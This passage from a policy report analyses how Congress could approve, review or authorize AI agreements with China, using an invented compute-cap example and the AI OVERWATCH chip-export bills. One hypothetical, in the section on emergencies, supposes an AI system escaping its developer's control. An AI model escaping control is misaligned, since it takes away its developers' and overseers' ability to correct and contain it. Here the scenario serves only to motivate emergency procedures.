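| Shaping the terms | Congress can set conditions in the statute, but only for problems it foresees | Congress can set conditions in the statute and press for changes during the review | Members can demand changes in return for their votes |
| Stopping an agreement | Takes two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes a repeal | Takes two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes a disapproval | Takes a majority of either chamber, or inaction |
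| Knowing the terms | Usually after officials finalize them | Before the agreement takes effect | Before the agreement takes effect |
| Speed | Immediate | A known delay | Weeks, years or never |
| Technical updating | Easy | Possible if the review is short | Slow if every change needs a vote |
| Credibility to partners | Partners learn little about support in Congress | A disapproval vote may expose weak support | Uncertain before the vote, stronger after it |

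A foreign government wants to know whether an agreement will take effect and whether it will last. After-the-fact approval makes an agreement least likely to take effect but most likely to last. Under a review scheme, an agreement is likely to take effect, but China would have good reason to doubt that an AI agreement would last if it survived only because the president vetoed Congress's disapproval.

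### Counting votes on a compute cap

The following agreement is invented. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training an AI model. The agreement has three main terms:

- No developer in either country may use more than 100 units of computation to train one model.
- Inspectors from each country may visit the other's large data centers.
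- The two governments revise the cap every six months.

Suppose the president, 48 senators and 215 representatives support the agreement. The other 52 senators and 220 representatives oppose it, and everyone votes. For the review scheme and the advance authorization, suppose also that an earlier Congress gave the president the power to enforce such agreements against American companies. The advance authorization is open, meaning that it sets no limits on the cap.

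| Form | What Congress does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post approval | The approval bill fails, 48–52 in the Senate and 215–220 in the House | The agreement does not take effect |
| Review-and-disapproval scheme with expedited procedures | A disapproval passes, 52–48 and 220–215, and the president vetoes it | The agreement takes effect |
| Open ex ante authorization | Nothing, because the law requires no vote | The agreement takes effect |

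Under ex post approval, the supporters are three votes short of a majority in each chamber. Under the review scheme, the opponents win both votes but are 15 senators and 70 representatives short of overriding the veto. Without expedited procedures, the 48 supporters in the Senate could filibuster the disapproval before it reached the president. Under the open authorization, opponents could try to repeal the law, but supporters could filibuster the repeal and the president could veto it.

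The form matters only when Congress is fairly closely divided. If 60 percent of each chamber supported the agreement, it would take effect under all three forms. If 70 percent of each chamber opposed it, Congress could block it or pass a law to undo it. Support for an agreement with China that restricts American companies could easily fall between those two levels.

The example also depends heavily on the enforcement power that the earlier Congress granted. The president does not clearly have that power today, so the 52 senators could stop the cap from binding American companies by refusing to pass a law to enforce it. Congress would lose most of this control when it passed a broad authorization, perhaps years before anyone negotiated a cap.

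### Changing one number

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models over time. Suppose that after six months the two governments agree to cut the cap from 100 units to 75 and change nothing else.

If the approving statute treats each revision of the compute cap as a new agreement, Congress would have to pass another law each time. Supporters would need to win two votes a year, and Congress might not act in time. In the 19 months that the USMCA took to enter into force, the cap would have come up for revision three times. If Congress did nothing, the cap would stay at 100, which might be tolerable. But if the agreement made each cap expire after six months, inaction would leave no cap.

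A review scheme could also be too slow for a commitment revised every six months. The nuclear agreement with Russia spent 212 calendar days in review in 2010, and at that pace the second revision would be due before the first took effect. The CLOUD Act's 90-day wait for revised data agreements would be short enough, as would a 30-day review like the one for arms sales. However, members who had to review a single number twice a year might soon stop paying attention.

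Under an open authorization, the new cap could take effect at once, but so could a cap of 10 units, which might stop most advanced training in the United States, or a cap of 1,000, which might restrict nobody.

Congress could avoid these problems by approving the core agreement and letting officials accept technical changes within limits. Suppose the statute allows any cap between 50 and 200 units and lets officials change it by no more than a quarter at a time. If the cap starts at 100, cuts of a quarter would take it to 75, then 56, then 42. The third cut, 18 months after the agreement began, would need a vote in Congress because it would take the cap below 50. The limit on each change prevents sudden shifts, and the overall range keeps small changes from adding up to a very different agreement.

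The statute should also require an American official to consent to each revision. If an international body could tighten the cap over American objections, Congress would be delegating power to people it cannot easily oversee. The official could publish the reasons and then wait 15 or 30 days, much as the Energy Department does for some decisions under nuclear agreements.

Officials could loosen the 100-unit cap without changing the number, by changing what counts toward it. For example, developers often continue training a model after its main training run, such as by rewarding it for good answers, and officials could stop counting that computation. Congress would therefore need to define how to count computation, or at least require officials to report any change in the method. It could leave the list of inspection sites to officials, but the right of foreign inspectors to enter private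 buildings should be in the part Congress approves.

### The fight over chip exports

Congress has been debating which default rule should apply to exports of advanced AI chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. Later that month, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to let Congress review such sales. Its rules changed as it moved through Congress:

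| Proposal | Most advanced chips, such as Blackwell | Less advanced chips, such as the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi bill, August 2025 | No sale to China unless Congress passes a law allowing that shipment | Same rule for all advanced AI chips |
| AI OVERWATCH, House bill, December 2025 | 30-day review; Congress can block a sale by enacting a joint resolution | Same rule |
| House committee version, January 2026 | Ban | 30-day review, or 60 days in summer, with the same power to block |
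| Senate bill, April 2026 | Ban | 30-day wait, or 60 days in summer, but no procedure for disapproval |
| Planned defense bill, December 2026 | Ban for at least 18 months | Reported 30-day window to block licenses |

According to congress.wiki's summary, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's bill would require something close to ex post approval for each shipment, after a security review by the Commerce Department. It has narrow exceptions, such as for American embassies. Under Mast's bill, opponents would instead need enough votes to block a shipment.

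The House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress, for each license, the buyer, the number of chips and the conditions of the sale. The department would also have to certify that it had enforceable ways to keep the buyer from helping a foreign military, and that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips.

Congress would have much less power to stop a sale. A resolution of disapproval would have to become law within the 30 days. The Senate committee could hold the resolution for the first ten days, and the president could take another ten, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If both used all their time, the two chambers would have about a week to vote and no time to override a veto. The House's fast track would be even weaker, because members could make a privileged motion only after the committee had released the resolution.

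The House committee approved an amended version 42–2 on January 21, 2026. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) explains that the bill closely follows the arms-sale law, under which members have introduced about 300 disapproval resolutions without blocking a sale. Khawam thinks the more useful oversight of arms sales happens in informal consultations before the formal notice. The chip bill does not provide for those consultations, and an administration that opposed review would have little reason to offer them. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, replied "Correct" when a social media user described the bill as an attack on presidential authority.

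The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced with four colleagues, kept the ban and the waiting period but left out the joint resolution. Congress could still pass a law against a sale, but opponents would have no special way to force a vote. Banks got a version into the Senate's annual defense bill in July. His summary, which the Indiana radio station WBIW published as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), mentions an 18-month ban and certifications to Congress but no vote to disapprove licenses.

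Support grew in November, after allegations that an Nvidia partner had helped China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the act in the final defense bill. The package would give Congress a 30-day window to block licenses for less advanced chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final text by December 4. Its wording matters because a waiting period like the one in the Senate bill would give members time to read a license but would not guarantee a vote.

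If the ban becomes law, it will restrict the president much more than the review will. While the ban lasts, he would need majorities in both chambers to change the law before he could promise China Blackwell chips, the more dangerous export. To promise H200 chips, he would need only enough support in Congress to sustain a veto.

The export review would partly solve the problem of nonbinding deals. If Trump promised Xi 100,000 H200 chips in a conversation, Congress might never see a written agreement, but each license would still have to go to Congress. The bill would not help Congress oversee a promise to withhold chips, because the government can keep that promise by refusing licenses. It also would not cover agreements on training limits or data center inspections.

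### Which mistake would be worse?

The case for advance authorization is that Congress can decide the important questions once and leave routine deals to officials. Suppose the United States wants to exchange warnings about dangerous AI failures with 30 countries. Congress could require each partner to protect company secrets and report incidents within a set time. Voting on each of the 30 agreements would add little, and some of the votes would probably never happen. The CLOUD Act's conditions on Britain show that setting terms in advance can work.

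Advance conditions would work less well for an agreement with China on training compute, because nobody knows which inspection methods China would accept or which ways of cheating would matter. Congress could leave these questions to the president, but that would give the president the most important decisions. It could instead write very strict conditions, but then the president might have to ask for a new law anyway.

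Khawam defends a review scheme even for the most advanced chips. A ban reflects the threat Congress sees when it passes the law, and may remain after the threat has changed because Congress rarely repeals laws. Review lets officials adjust and quietly withdraw a bad proposal when they learn that members object. He recognizes that this depends on an administration willing to take those objections seriously.

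Review also appeals to people who think even an imperfect AI agreement would be much safer than none. In the invented example, the compute cap would fail under ex post approval because it is three votes short in each chamber. If racing to build more powerful models could cause a catastrophe, it may seem reckless to let a handful of members stop an agreement that the president and nearly half of Congress support.

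People who worry more about a bad agreement should prefer after-the-fact approval. The president might accept inspections that China can evade, or trade away an American lead for help on an unrelated issue. Some of the damage would be permanent, because a later Congress could not take back what Chinese inspectors had learned in American data centers. Requiring a vote would also make it harder to impose a cap on American companies when most representatives oppose it, and an agreement that Congress had approved would probably have a better chance of lasting.

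A mandatory vote would be most dangerous in an emergency. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control, and the United States and China agree within two days to stop training similar systems. Congress might be in recess, or members might support the halt but disagree about inspections. If the agreement could not take effect without a vote, both countries might keep training until Congress voted.

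Congress could prepare for this by letting the president bring an urgent agreement into force for 90 days, after which it would lapse unless Congress approved it. The compute cap with 48 supporters in the Senate would then last for 90 days instead of failing immediately. The law would have to bar the president from renewing the agreement, since presidents have stretched emergency powers before, as Trump did with arms sales in 2019. China might also refuse to give up much for an agreement that could lapse so soon. A temporary halt in training would probably be easier to obtain than access to data centers, since each side could resume training if the agreement lapsed.

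### Writing the review law

Congress could adapt section 123's two tracks to AI, so that ordinary agreements go through review while the most consequential ones need approval. It could leave the executive branch less room for interpretation than section 123 does by making the track depend on factual questions. An agreement would need an approval law if it limited what private companies may train or admitted foreign inspectors to private property. Letting a committee choose the track would probably be an unconstitutional legislative veto.

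The list would need to include the terms members care about, and section 123's criteria did not include them on Saudi enrichment. An AI list would probably become outdated much sooner than the nuclear one.

A law that covered only binding agreements would miss nearly everything the United States has promised on AI so far. It would also give presidents a reason to avoid binding agreements. An AI law could cover both binding and nonbinding agreements, as the Iran review act does. It should expressly include agreements made under military and intelligence authorities, to avoid the gap in the Case Act. Congress would not want to review every promise to hold a meeting or share a paper, so it could limit the law to promises to restrict training, admit inspectors, or release controlled chips or model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned).

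Side letters like those in the Saudi package require another rule. Congress could start the review period only after receiving every annex and side letter, along with a written account of any spoken promises. A named official would certify that the package was complete. The president could not use the law's enforcement powers until the review ended, so he could not avoid the wait by submitting nothing.

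An administration could still claim that the law did not apply, as the Trump administration did with the Iran memorandum. But a compute cap would probably be easier to challenge in court than sanctions relief. A company ordered to stop training a valuable model would have a concrete injury, like the importers who challenged Trump's tariffs. A promise to sell more chips to China would be harder to challenge because few people could show that it had harmed them directly.

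Congress also has to make sure that a vote can happen in time. A better timetable than section 123's would:

- count calendar days, with an extension for long recesses;
- release a resolution from committee automatically in both chambers and guarantee it a floor vote;
- leave at least three weeks after the last scheduled vote for a veto and an attempt to override it;
- say what happens if Congress adjourns for the last time before the review ends.

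Under a review scheme, fast-track rules would guarantee opponents a vote, but the president could still veto a disapproval. Under after-the-fact approval, the same rules would help supporters more, because a committee or a filibuster could not block an agreement that had majority support.

An expiration date would give Congress more power over an authorization or review scheme, because the president would need majorities in both chambers to renew his powers. It would have to apply to his power to enforce existing agreements as well as his power to make new ones, or the compute cap could continue indefinitely after the authorization expired. A short expiration date would also make the American promise less valuable to China, which might wait to see whether Congress renewed the law before giving up anything important.

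Spending limits could give Congress some control over agreements that need staff and equipment. If Congress funded the inspections one year at a time, either chamber could stop the American part of them by refusing to approve the next year's money. The president could not restore the money with a veto. But an unrelated budget dispute might also stop the inspections, and China could then accuse the United States of breaking the agreement even though most members of Congress wanted to keep it.
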